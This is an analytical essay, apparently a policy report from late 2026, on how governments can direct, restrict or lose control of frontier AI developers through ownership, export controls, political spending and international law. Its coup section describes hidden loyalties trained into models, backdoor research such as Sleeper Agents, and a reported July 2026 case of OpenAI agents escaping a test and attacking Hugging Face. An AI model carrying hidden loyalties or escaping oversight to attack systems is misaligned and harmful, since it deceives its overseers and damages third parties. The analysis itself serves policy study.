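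Governments have the most power over people and machines on their own territory, because their police can enter buildings and their courts can jail managers. A government can also compel a company registered under its laws, for example by suspending its directors, but it cannot make another government hand over the company's foreign factories. Owners can direct a firm if their shares carry enough votes, so a government that controls those owners can direct it too. A government whose people are only customers can fine the firm or close its market, but it has to bargain because the firm can decide to leave.

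A company's legal registration is the easiest of its ties to a country to change. In March 2018 President Trump blocked Broadcom, a chip company registered in Singapore but with many of its managers in California, from buying its American rival Qualcomm. Broadcom moved its registration to the United States the next month. It now supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and owns some of Anthropic's shares.

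### The Navy and Marconi

In 1919, the US Navy worried about foreign ownership of radio. The largest radio company in the United States, American Marconi, was an affiliate of the British Marconi company. The American company General Electric made the best long-distance transmitter, the Alexanderson alternator. British Marconi wanted to buy 24 alternators for itself and its affiliate, for about $3 million, along with exclusive rights. British firms already dominated the world's cables, and naval officers feared that they would dominate radio too.

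The Navy had no legal power to stop GE from selling its radio transmitters to British Marconi. In April 1919 Rear Admiral William Bullard, the Navy's director of communications, asked GE not to go ahead. GE would lose its main customer for the machines if it agreed, so Owen Young, a senior GE lawyer, proposed an American company that would use them itself. GE set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October. RCA took over American Marconi's stations and patents, and GE bought British Marconi's shares in American Marconi.

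RCA's rules let foreigners vote no more than 20% of its stock and required its directors and officers to be American citizens. A government representative could attend board meetings and speak, but not vote.

American Marconi had much less choice than GE. The Navy had taken over its high-power stations when the United States entered the war in 1917 and had not yet returned them. GE could have sold its alternators despite the Navy's displeasure, although that would have been unwise for a company with so much government business.

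Despite the limit on foreign shareholders, RCA and British Marconi agreed within weeks to share patents and divide the world between them, with RCA taking the United States and Marconi the British Empire. Congress put a similar one-fifth limit into radio law in 1927. In 1985 Rupert Murdoch, an Australian, became an American citizen so he could buy television stations.

### Foreign money in American developers

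SoftBank has the largest known foreign stake in a leading American developer. It finished paying for its latest investment in OpenAI in October 2026, bringing its holding to about 13%, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). That stake would have been within RCA's limit on foreign ownership. Other foreign holdings are harder to measure because developers disclose few of them.

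| Investor | Home | Developer | Published holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Japan | OpenAI | About 13%, for $64.6 billion |
| MGX, a state-backed fund | Abu Dhabi | OpenAI | No percentage published |
| GIC, a state fund | Singapore | Anthropic | Reported investment of $4.5 billion; less than 5% of the shares |
| TSMC Partners, part of the chipmaker TSMC | Taiwan | Anthropic | Non-voting shares, bought in November 2026 |

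The figure for GIC comes from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, which notes that Anthropic's prospectus generally does not name investors with less than 5%.

SoftBank's stake does not let it run OpenAI, because a non-profit foundation appoints the board. But investors can still negotiate before they invest. In November OpenAI closed $11 billion of a funding round, with money from SoftBank and MGX. It had hoped the round would reach $30 billion. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reports that OpenAI had initially sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

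Anthropic raised far more that month. On 19 November it listed on the Nasdaq at $83 a share, in the largest public offering on record. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, calculates that the public sale and a private sale to seven technology companies raised about $107 billion before the banks sold extra shares. Six of the buyers were American, and the seventh was TSMC Partners.

Anthropic's IPO widened its ownership without giving the new owners much power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company belonging to the seven founders, that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. That vote elects only three of the seven directors, and Anthropic's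 independent trust elects the other four.

The ordinary voting shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so a foreign state fund that bought a tenth of them would have about 5%. It would have no say over four of the seats, and the founders could outvote it on the other three even if it bought every ordinary voting share.

The offering reduced Anthropic's control over who owns it. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national-security grounds, and an Abu Dhabi state fund bought the largest part. Now anyone can buy shares on the stock exchange. The non-voting shares also generally become voting shares when Amazon, Google or another partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. As long as the founders keep their special share, these sales only change who shares the 49.9%.

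The US government can still screen foreign investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), made up of several government departments, reviews their investments for security risks, and the president can block a deal. CFIUS generally does not review purely passive holdings of up to 10%. In companies with sensitive technology, however, even a small stake can prompt a review if it comes with a board seat or access to technical secrets, so Gulf funds have good reason not to ask for either.

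Amodei wrote in a memo to staff, which leaked in July 2025, that he planned to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, although he disliked the thought of enriching authoritarian rulers. He still opposed building large training centres in the Gulf, because governments there could use control of the computers to gain military power or put pressure on democracies.

### Data centres and laboratories abroad

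OpenAI has made the opposite choice about data centres. In May 2025 it joined Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco in announcing Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing centre that the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 would build. Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed in autumn 2026 to supply models to the state oil company ADNOC, using computers in the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser, chairs both G42, OpenAI's partner in building data centres, and MGX, an investor in OpenAI.

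The UAE could shut down the site or seize the chips, but it would then struggle to get more because large shipments of advanced chips need an American export licence. This dependence has already changed the behaviour of G42, which agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Copied model weights would be a more lasting loss than seized chips, because the UAE could keep using the weights without American permission if it had enough computers. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping its newest models out of the Gulf, though it would then get less use out of the site.

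Data centres abroad are also exposed to their hosts' enemies. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain.

Britain is in a different position with DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for a reported £400 million. At the time, Britain had no dedicated law for screening such purchases on security grounds. The National Security and Investment Act, in force since 2022, covers AI companies but applies only to deals from November 2020 onward. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence, but Google reportedly ended the talks in 2021. In 2023, Google merged its other main AI research group into DeepMind.

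Many of the people who develop Google's Gemini models work in London, so a British order could interrupt their work. But Google runs the models in its own data centres around the world, and the British government could not get the models by taking over an office. It could slow Google down, but it would probably lose the laboratory by doing so.

### When a state overrides the owner

In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give himself power to block decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers need in large numbers, and officials feared that its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production to China. Days later, a court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang and gave an independent manager control of nearly all of Wingtech's voting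 rights in Nexperia.

The Dutch controlled the company but not its factory in Dongguan, in southern China. About 70% of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging and testing. On 4 October China's commerce ministry banned exports from the Chinese operation, and carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda cut production in North America. China relaxed the ban in November, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order, though Zhang remained suspended under the court's ruling. By then the Chinese operation had begun refusing instructions from Nijmegen.

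The United States influenced the outcome without owning any of Nexperia. It had put Wingtech on an export blacklist in December 2024 and was preparing to extend the restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Court documents showed that American officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to win an exemption.

Moving to Singapore did not put the start-up Manus beyond the Chinese government's reach, because China still had power over the people who built it. Its Chinese founders began the work in China and moved the headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025, the year its AI agent became popular. In December Meta agreed to buy the company for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened a review in January 2026 under its rules on technology exports and overseas investment, and in March the press reported that two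 founders could not leave China. In April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

The United States has treated foreign owners in a similar way. A 2024 law required ByteDance to cut its stake in TikTok's American business to below 20% or lose access to app stores. In January 2026 a joint venture took over that business, with Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX each holding 15% and ByteDance keeping 19.9%. Because China restricts export of the recommendation algorithm, ByteDance still owns it and licenses it to the venture. Either government could block the sale, so the deal had to satisfy both.

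A government can even block a sale between two foreign companies. finanzen.at's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026) includes a November report that China had stopped ABB, a Swiss engineering group, from selling its robotics business to SoftBank. A few days later, the two companies were reportedly considering separating the Chinese part of the business. ABB makes robots in Shanghai and sells many of them in China, so ignoring the decision would have been expensive.

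### Chip licences as control over foreign firms

Washington can also restrict a company that has none of the four ties to the United States, by controlling what it buys. American firms design most advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, partly with American software and machinery. The "foreign direct product rule" extends US export law to foreign goods made with such software or machinery. A factory in Taiwan may therefore need American permission to supply a customer in China.

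The United States began restricting advanced chip sales to China in 2022. After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its newest. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the January 2026 conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, US laboratories had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied when the chips passed through the United States on the way to China.

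Washington approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 100,000, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). But Beijing required its own import licences and kept most of each allowance out of the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 were still in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

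Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that shipments had stopped but did not explain why. Beijing's limits are the most likely reason, since Nvidia had little reason to add to the chips already in Hong Kong. Washington had also just tightened its own rules.

Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia, which gave them computing power without importing the chips. From 19 November, the new American rules required data centres outside the United States to have an American licence to provide Chinese clients with large amounts of computing power. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports an estimate that such centres supplied about 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms. Tencent warned that its next model could take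 longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data-centre plans. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian centre that would have served ByteDance.

Washington had, in effect, regulated a contract between a Malaysian landlord and a Chinese tenant. But this only lets it withhold chips. It can't make Alibaba do anything, and it has to know who the real customers are. NPR reports that the Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, for possible smuggling. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

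Controls also give the buyer a reason to find another supplier. Jensen Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors, and Beijing's own import limits are meant to build up those competitors too. Chinese chips still lag, so the controls hurt Chinese developers now. Washington will lose some of this power as Chinese chips improve, whether or not it sells the H200, because Beijing has decided to reduce its dependence.

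### Anthropic, tie by tie

In the table below, "stop" means halting most of the company's work within days, and "slow" means reducing its computing power, staff or revenue. "Sell" means the holder can only get rid of its shares.

| Tie | Country | What connects it to Anthropic | Most it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | United States | A Delaware corporation with its headquarters in San Francisco | Stop |
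| Computers | United States | Nearly all the main suppliers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX | Stop |
| Computers | Britain | Some capacity from Nscale, a British company | Slow |
| Chips | Taiwan | TSMC's factories | Slow |
| Staff | United States | Most employees | Stop |
| Staff | Britain, Ireland, Switzerland, Japan and others | Smaller offices | Slow |
| Shares | Singapore, the Gulf states, Taiwan | Small or non-voting stakes | Sell |
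| Customers | European Union, Japan, India and others | Sales, on terms that local law can restrict | Slow |
| Customers | China | None that Anthropic knowingly accepts | Almost nothing directly |

The United States can stop Anthropic in several ways, and in June 2026 it needed only an export order to take two models offline. A foreign court could order the company to leave that country's market, but it would have to ask an American court to act against the company in San Francisco.

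Amazon has very different powers over Anthropic as a shareholder and as a supplier of computing. As a shareholder, it can only sell its shares. As a supplier, it rents machines to Anthropic under a contract worth at least $110 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also bring in customers, and Lichtenberg reports that between January and September 2026 Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue from sales through their marketplaces. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own computing needs first. An American court could hold Amazon to its contract, but Anthropic might lose months of work while it waited.

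A state fund that sold its Anthropic shares would push down the price without taking any money out of the company. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales. OpenAI's foreign investors have more influence, because OpenAI still needs their next payment. If SoftBank and MGX withheld it, OpenAI would have to find the money elsewhere or build more slowly.

Foreign customers have less leverage than one would expect from how many there are, because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China. A European ministry that gave up Claude would probably choose another American model or a Chinese one, so it could hurt Anthropic without becoming less dependent on foreign suppliers. The largest customers matter more. Five of them, which Anthropic did not name, supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according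 to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

Anthropic has little to lose in China and has cut off Chinese-controlled customers. Zhou (2026) notes in *The China Clause* that the company's filing instead warns investors that Washington might restrict its dealings with anyone linked to China. Beijing's strongest leverage over Anthropic is through Taiwan. A blockade of the island would leave the company's existing computers running but cut off most of the chips it needs to grow. It would do the same to OpenAI, Google and any Chinese developer that still depends on chips from TSMC.

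## Could a company use the technology against its own government?

The US government could stop Anthropic in several ways, but only if officials can give the orders and people carry them out. A company that wanted to escape this control could try to seize power, move its work out of the government's reach, or use money and expertise to shape policy. No company has overthrown the government of a modern industrial country, and attempts to move beyond such a government's reach have mostly failed. Companies routinely try to shape policy, and AI companies and their leaders spent heavily on it in 2026.

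### How AI could make a coup easier

A coup needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep working, and undecided people have to believe that the plotters will win. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag legislators out, and the legislators voted down the decree within hours.

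*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the Oxford research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. It deals mainly with future systems that outperform people at most of the relevant work, and describes three ways a small group could use them.

| Method | How it would work | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing people | Leaders give the work of soldiers, police and officials to AI systems that follow only their orders | Machines that can do most of that work, authority to deploy them, and no built-in refusal of illegal orders |
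| Hidden loyalties | Someone at a developer secretly trains a model to serve them, and the government installs it | Control of training without colleagues noticing, a model that passes the customer's tests, and wide use in weapons or other critical systems |
| Exclusive access | A few people use the best system for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design while everyone else has weaker ones | A large lead, enough computing power, secrecy or willing colleagues, and time to turn the advantage into physical force |

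A company has no army to automate, so its most plausible route is to put hidden loyalties in models the government uses. The government would then supply the weapons and networks. Judge Lin found that Anthropic can't alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it, but that wouldn't prevent this, because a hidden loyalty would already be in the weights.

Researchers at Anthropic have tested whether hidden behaviour in a model can be removed or detected. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had only the access an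 ordinary customer gets, failed. A government that wants to check a model for hidden loyalties will therefore probably need to see its weights and training data, which developers rarely hand over.

Many researchers now work on each frontier model, so a conspirator would have to deceive or recruit a good number of them. Davidson and colleagues worry that once AI systems do that research, a single executive could give the instructions, and a compromised model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build.

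### What stands in the way

The most obvious obstacle is the government's physical force. A developer's data centres stand on some state's territory and draw electricity from a grid, its staff live in ordinary houses, and it has only security guards against police and soldiers. A developer that openly defied its government could have its power cut the same day. This obstacle would do more to stop a company that used its own machines to fight than one whose models had hidden loyalties, because closing the developer's offices would not remove its models from military networks.

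Rival developers could also help a government. The Pentagon would have comparable models from other companies, which it could use to defend itself and to check the suspect model.

Cloud providers could cut off OpenAI and Anthropic if they knew what the companies were doing, but Google and SpaceX have their own machines. Employees are better placed to find out, and they still have some influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million political donation in 2026 after staff criticized it heavily, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But staff can also side with their leader, as OpenAI's did with Sam Altman in 2023.

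One reader who commented online on *AI-Enabled Coups* raised a practical objection to trusting AI with a coup. Anyone attempting it, the reader argued, would make it easy for the AI systems to take power themselves, because the plotters could not easily use people to keep the systems in check. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI has called it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. A chief executive planning a coup could not count on such agents to follow orders. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, so the government can't count on a developer to notice what its systems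 are doing.

### If one developer got far ahead

Most of these replies depend on people having time to react and on no developer being far ahead of the others. Neither condition would hold if the dominance camp is right that a small lead will compound once AI systems do most AI research.

| Reply | If progress becomes very fast | If one developer gains a long lead |
|---|---|---|
| The state controls territory and power | Holds, if officials act within days or weeks | Holds until the leader has weapons or copies of its models that the state can't reach |
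| The state has police and an army | Holds while people do the fighting | Weakens if the army buys its AI from the leader |
| Rivals are close behind | Weakens, because a gap of weeks could matter | Fails |
| Cloud providers can refuse | Weakens, because they have less time to notice | Mostly unchanged |
| Employees can refuse | Weakens as AI does more of their work | Mostly unchanged |

The evidence from 2026 does not show one developer getting far ahead of the rest. In an old investor pitch quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all had models close enough to Anthropic's for the Pentagon to move most of its classified work to them within about seven months. The Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in the July cyber test, but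 Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap is narrowing.

Those comparisons mostly cover models that outsiders can use. Between April and June, only Anthropic's 50 or so partners could use Mythos Preview's hacking ability, which is a mild version of exclusive access. The government knew about it because Anthropic chose to talk to officials. A developer that kept quiet could have a longer lead than anyone outside realised. So the gap between public models is reassuring about a coup today, but less so about one by a developer that has automated its own research.

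### Moving out of reach

Some technology investors would rather escape their government's authority than overthrow it. Atal and colleagues describe a 2021 plan by Nevada's governor, Steve Sisolak, to let a technology company set up its own local government, with taxes, school districts and courts, if it bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion. He soon dropped the idea because the public reaction was so hostile. Praxis, a company that wants to found a new state, tried to buy Greenland, but its founder reported that the Greenlanders "do not want to be bought".

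Honduras went further and let investors run zones with their own rules. One of these zones, Próspera, had backing from American technology investors. In 2022 the Honduran congress repealed the law that allowed the zones, and in 2024 the supreme court struck it down. Próspera is demanding billions of dollars in compensation through international arbitration, so the investors still have some leverage, but their right to govern depended on a law that the state could change.

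A frontier developer would find it even harder to leave, because besides land it would need a host country with spare electricity and American permission to import the chips. Moving to space would not put it beyond the government's reach either. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the American communications regulator to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. Police could not physically enter them, but SpaceX needs licences to launch and operate them. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States must supervise what American companies do in orbit.

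### The money in the 2026 elections

Influencing a government is much easier. Two groups led the AI industry's spending on the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, began in August 2025 with money from Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants stricter rules, has support from Anthropic and Amodei.

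| Source of money | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | More than $445 million | Includes about $224 million for Republicans in Texas |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $116 million | Mostly Republicans |
| Meta | $65 million, of which it took back $25 million | Four political groups |
| Public First | More than $63 million | Candidates who favour stricter AI rules |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Candidates of both parties, many in safe seats |
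| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million | Mostly Republicans |

The rows overlap because some of the donors fund the groups, and much of the money had little to do with AI. The figures for the two groups and Musk's total come from NDTV Profit. The other individual totals come from Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, and Meta's total comes from Anastasakos (2026), *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*.

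Anthropic's own election spending is harder to determine. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the company supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the Public First network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave to a non-profit on the condition that nobody spend its money on elections. Such a gift can still free other donors' money for campaigns.

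Companies also paid lobbyists. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% on a year earlier. Infobae could add up the filings to only $5.79 million, because the companies used different accounting methods. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending alone at $5.9 million. These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's $2.11 million was about 0.02% of a quarter's revenue at the rate it had reached in May, so it could easily afford to spend many times more.

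### What the money achieved

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 of them won, but many of the winners would have won anyway. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, lost after Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. He blamed the industry's money, but Public First, which also used AI money, had spent about $15 million supporting him. His loss then helped turn donors and voters against Leading the Future.

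Other spending failed more clearly. Leading the Future's network spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a seat her party had considered safe. It also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Musk's candidates lost nearly every statewide race in Texas. In an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters in 43 cities also approved restrictions on data centres.

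Money seems to have mattered more in California's legislative races, where voters know less about the candidates. Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026) reports that technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million and that almost all the candidates they favoured won. In one Assembly district, Mark Pulido won the seat after outside groups spent $9.2 million to help him and attack Ada Briceño, a labour leader whose own polling had put her well ahead. Most of that money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and a cryptocurrency billionaire.

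Winning elections does not guarantee a change in policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although large technology companies had lobbied for the ban. In September 2026 the cryptocurrency industry's main bill failed to advance in the Senate by 49 votes to 50, although the industry had spent even more on politics (Truthout, *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*).

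Blocking a law is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto them, so an industry that is content with the existing rules needs only a Senate minority or one friendly president. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which gave the industry part of what the Senate had refused. Truthout treats the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 as proof that Silicon Valley holds the real power, but Trump had long favoured light regulation, and donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them. His administration also blacklisted Anthropic and forced two of its models offline, which fits better with individual companies gaining or losing the president's favour than with the industry running the government.

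### People and expertise

Some officials who make AI policy came from the industry. In 2025 Trump appointed David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, a former executive of the AI company Scale AI, as his science adviser. Sacks championed the order against state laws. In November 2026 Scott Sakakihara, a former Palantir executive, won a seat in California's senate with help from a group that Meta funds. Officials also move into the industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

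A government that wants to understand frontier AI has to hire people who have worked on it, so some movement of staff from AI companies into government is useful. It becomes a problem if officials expect to return to the companies they oversee or keep investments in them.

Governments depend on the developers for technical judgment even when nobody changes jobs. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts asked four developers to forecast the risks of their own future models. Under the September accord, the companies choose their auditors. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI and two private research groups, METR and Redwood. A company can benefit from this without lying, by emphasising the risks that its own products handle well or the risks of a competitor's products. Another American company's warning reportedly prompted the June order against Anthropic. The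 warning may have been accurate, but officials dropped the restriction within three weeks.

A government can reduce this dependence. The Federal Trade Commission has used civil subpoenas to demand information from Anthropic and OpenAI about their safety incidents. Britain founded a public institute in 2023 to test frontier models and hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's initial funding was £100 million, about as much as Leading the Future raised for a single election.

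### The same systems in a government's hands

A coup from inside a government would need fewer steps than one from a company. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, distinguishes between military coups that use AI, private groups that build their own armed force, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks on their power. A company that builds its own force needs factories and weapons, and has to hide them from the police. A president already commands an army, can order it to buy AI systems, and can classify what they do.

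Officials face more legal checks than a company's chief executive does, including courts, a legislature and elections. But these checks need people to enforce them. If AI systems that followed only the president's orders had replaced the South Korean troops in 2024, legislators might never have reached the vote to lift martial law. Amadori and colleagues make the related point that the dominance camp's argument does not establish that a state that wins the AI race would stay stable at home.

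In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, that would both help someone trying to hold power illegally. Hegseth did not want any supplier to have a veto, and a supplier with hidden control over the armed forces' weapons would be the extreme case of what he feared. Removing the company's limits reduces the risk from the company but increases the risk from whoever commands the system.

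Davidson and colleagues propose measures against both. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several parties. Governments would buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, which a single government project would make impossible. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes the refusals legally awkward. A contract for "lawful operational use" would not entitle anyone to the model's help with a coup, but the model would have to recognise the order as unlawful, probably without being able to ask anyone.

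## How should balance-of-power reasoning change?

If a company seized a state, it would become a government, and the usual theory would apply to it again. Today's AI developers fit the theory less well because each answers partly to a government and partly to its owners. Private companies that hold decisive technology complicate all four of the usual tasks in balance-of-power analysis: estimating how strong each state is, working out who did what, interpreting threats and promises, and predicting how rivals will respond.

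### How much can the government direct?

Most comparisons add up what is inside a country's borders. Clancy and Naugle also propose a measure of "AI sovereignty", the share of a country's computing power and leading models that comes from domestic sources. A country whose own companies supplied all of both would score 100%, even if its government could not use any of their computers.

Mobilizable power is a better guide to what a government can do than the total capability of its country's firms. A simple estimate of it multiplies that capability by the share the government can direct. Nobody has measured that share for any country, so any numerical example would be hypothetical.

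Suppose Country A's firms hold 100 units of capability and its government can direct 40% of them, while Country B's firms hold 60 units and its government can direct 80%. B's government can then direct more capability than A's, 48 units to 40, even though A looks far stronger by the usual count of total capability.

Suppose A's government coerces its firms and raises the share of their capability it can mobilize to 70%. The firms will probably lose some capability, if only because staff leave. If they had 57 units left, A could mobilize about 40, the same as before, so coercion increases A's mobilizable power only if the firms lose less than about 43% of their capability. To overtake B, A needs more than 48 mobilizable units, so its firms can lose only about 31%.

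| A's share after coercion | Loss that leaves A no better off | Loss that leaves A level with B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 43% | 31% |
| 90% | 56% | 47% |

The damage may also come slowly. Suppose A's firms would grow their capability by 50% a year if left alone and by 20% a year under coercion. Coercion raises A's mobilizable power from 40 to 70 at the start, but after about two and a half years A has less than it would have had without coercion. A government that expects a war next year might accept that, but one that expects decades of rivalry probably should not.

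A government's share of control over a company's technology depends on what it wants the company to do, so a single number is not enough. In June 2026 Washington got Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours, so its share was close to 100% for stopping a release. Its share would have been much lower for making Anthropic's researchers build something new. How quickly a government can change suppliers also matters, since the Pentagon needed about seven months to move its classified work to other companies.

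Capabilities also can't simply be added together. Ten mediocre models may miss a software flaw that one excellent model would find. Some of a country's capability is available to its rivals. If B's army can download models that A's firms have published, and they add 10 units to its capability, B's lead grows to 58 against 40.

Each government also has to guess what share of domestic firms' capability the other can direct. A's officials know they can direct only 40 units against B's 48. B's officials may assume that A's government, like their own, can direct 80% of its firms' capability, and so compare 80 units with their 48. Both governments then believe they are behind, so both have a reason to race.

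### When is a company's act the state's act?

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. United Nations' *State responsibility* lists no treaty based on them, but international courts treat much of their content as existing law. The general rule is that a state does not answer for what private people and companies do. The exceptions that matter most for AI developers are these:

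- A company acts for the state when it uses government powers that national law has given it, as a private prison guard does. This holds even if the company exceeds its powers or ignores instructions.
- A company acts for the state when it follows the state's instructions, or when the state directs or controls the particular operation.
- A company's act becomes the state's if the government later adopts it as its own. Iran did this after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Merely approving of an act is not enough.

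Under these rules, Britain would probably have been responsible for the East India Company's wars, including those that ministers did not want, because the company fought under powers granted by the Crown. No AI developer has such powers, so the important test is state control.

Under international law, a state is not usually responsible for what a group or company does just because it provides money or owns a stake. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but not for everything the contras did, although they depended heavily on American help. An international tribunal later accepted a looser test of state control for armed groups in the former Yugoslavia. Even a wholly state-owned company normally counts as separate from the state, unless the government uses its ownership to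 get a particular result. The US government's 10% stake in Intel therefore does not make the United States responsible for what Intel does.

Recent events would come out roughly as follows.

| Event | Is it the state's act? |
|---|---|
| SpaceX refuses Ukraine's request for coverage near Crimea, 2022 | Probably not under the general rules |
| Anthropic withdraws two models after the Commerce Department's order, June 2026 | The order is. Anthropic chose to cut off American users as well |
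| OpenAI delays GPT-5.6 at the government's request, June 2026 | The request is. The delay may be too, if the request amounted to an instruction |
| The NSA reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | No, on the known facts |

A government can still be responsible for failing to prevent harm. The court in the Tehran case held Iran responsible for not protecting the embassy, even before Iran endorsed the seizure. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* applies similar reasoning to states that develop or buy a military AI system without making sure it complies with international law. A government could not blame the supplier for a flaw that the government should have caught.

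Space law is stricter, because article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty* makes states responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies. Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds* sets out two readings. On the traditional one, the United States answers for SpaceX's activities in orbit much as it does for NASA's, while on the other it answers only for conduct that the general rules already attribute to it. Governments have no such treaty for AI, but signing one would give each a strong reason to supervise its developers closely.

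Rival governments may not wait for a legal analysis before responding. According to Open Forum's *Running amok*, Hugging Face at first suspected a deliberate attack by a frontier laboratory, presumably a Chinese one. The agents responsible belonged to an American company, and nobody had told them to attack. Hugging Face is a business and did not retaliate, but a defence ministry with the same mistaken suspicion during a crisis over Taiwan might have.

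### Signals that governments do not control

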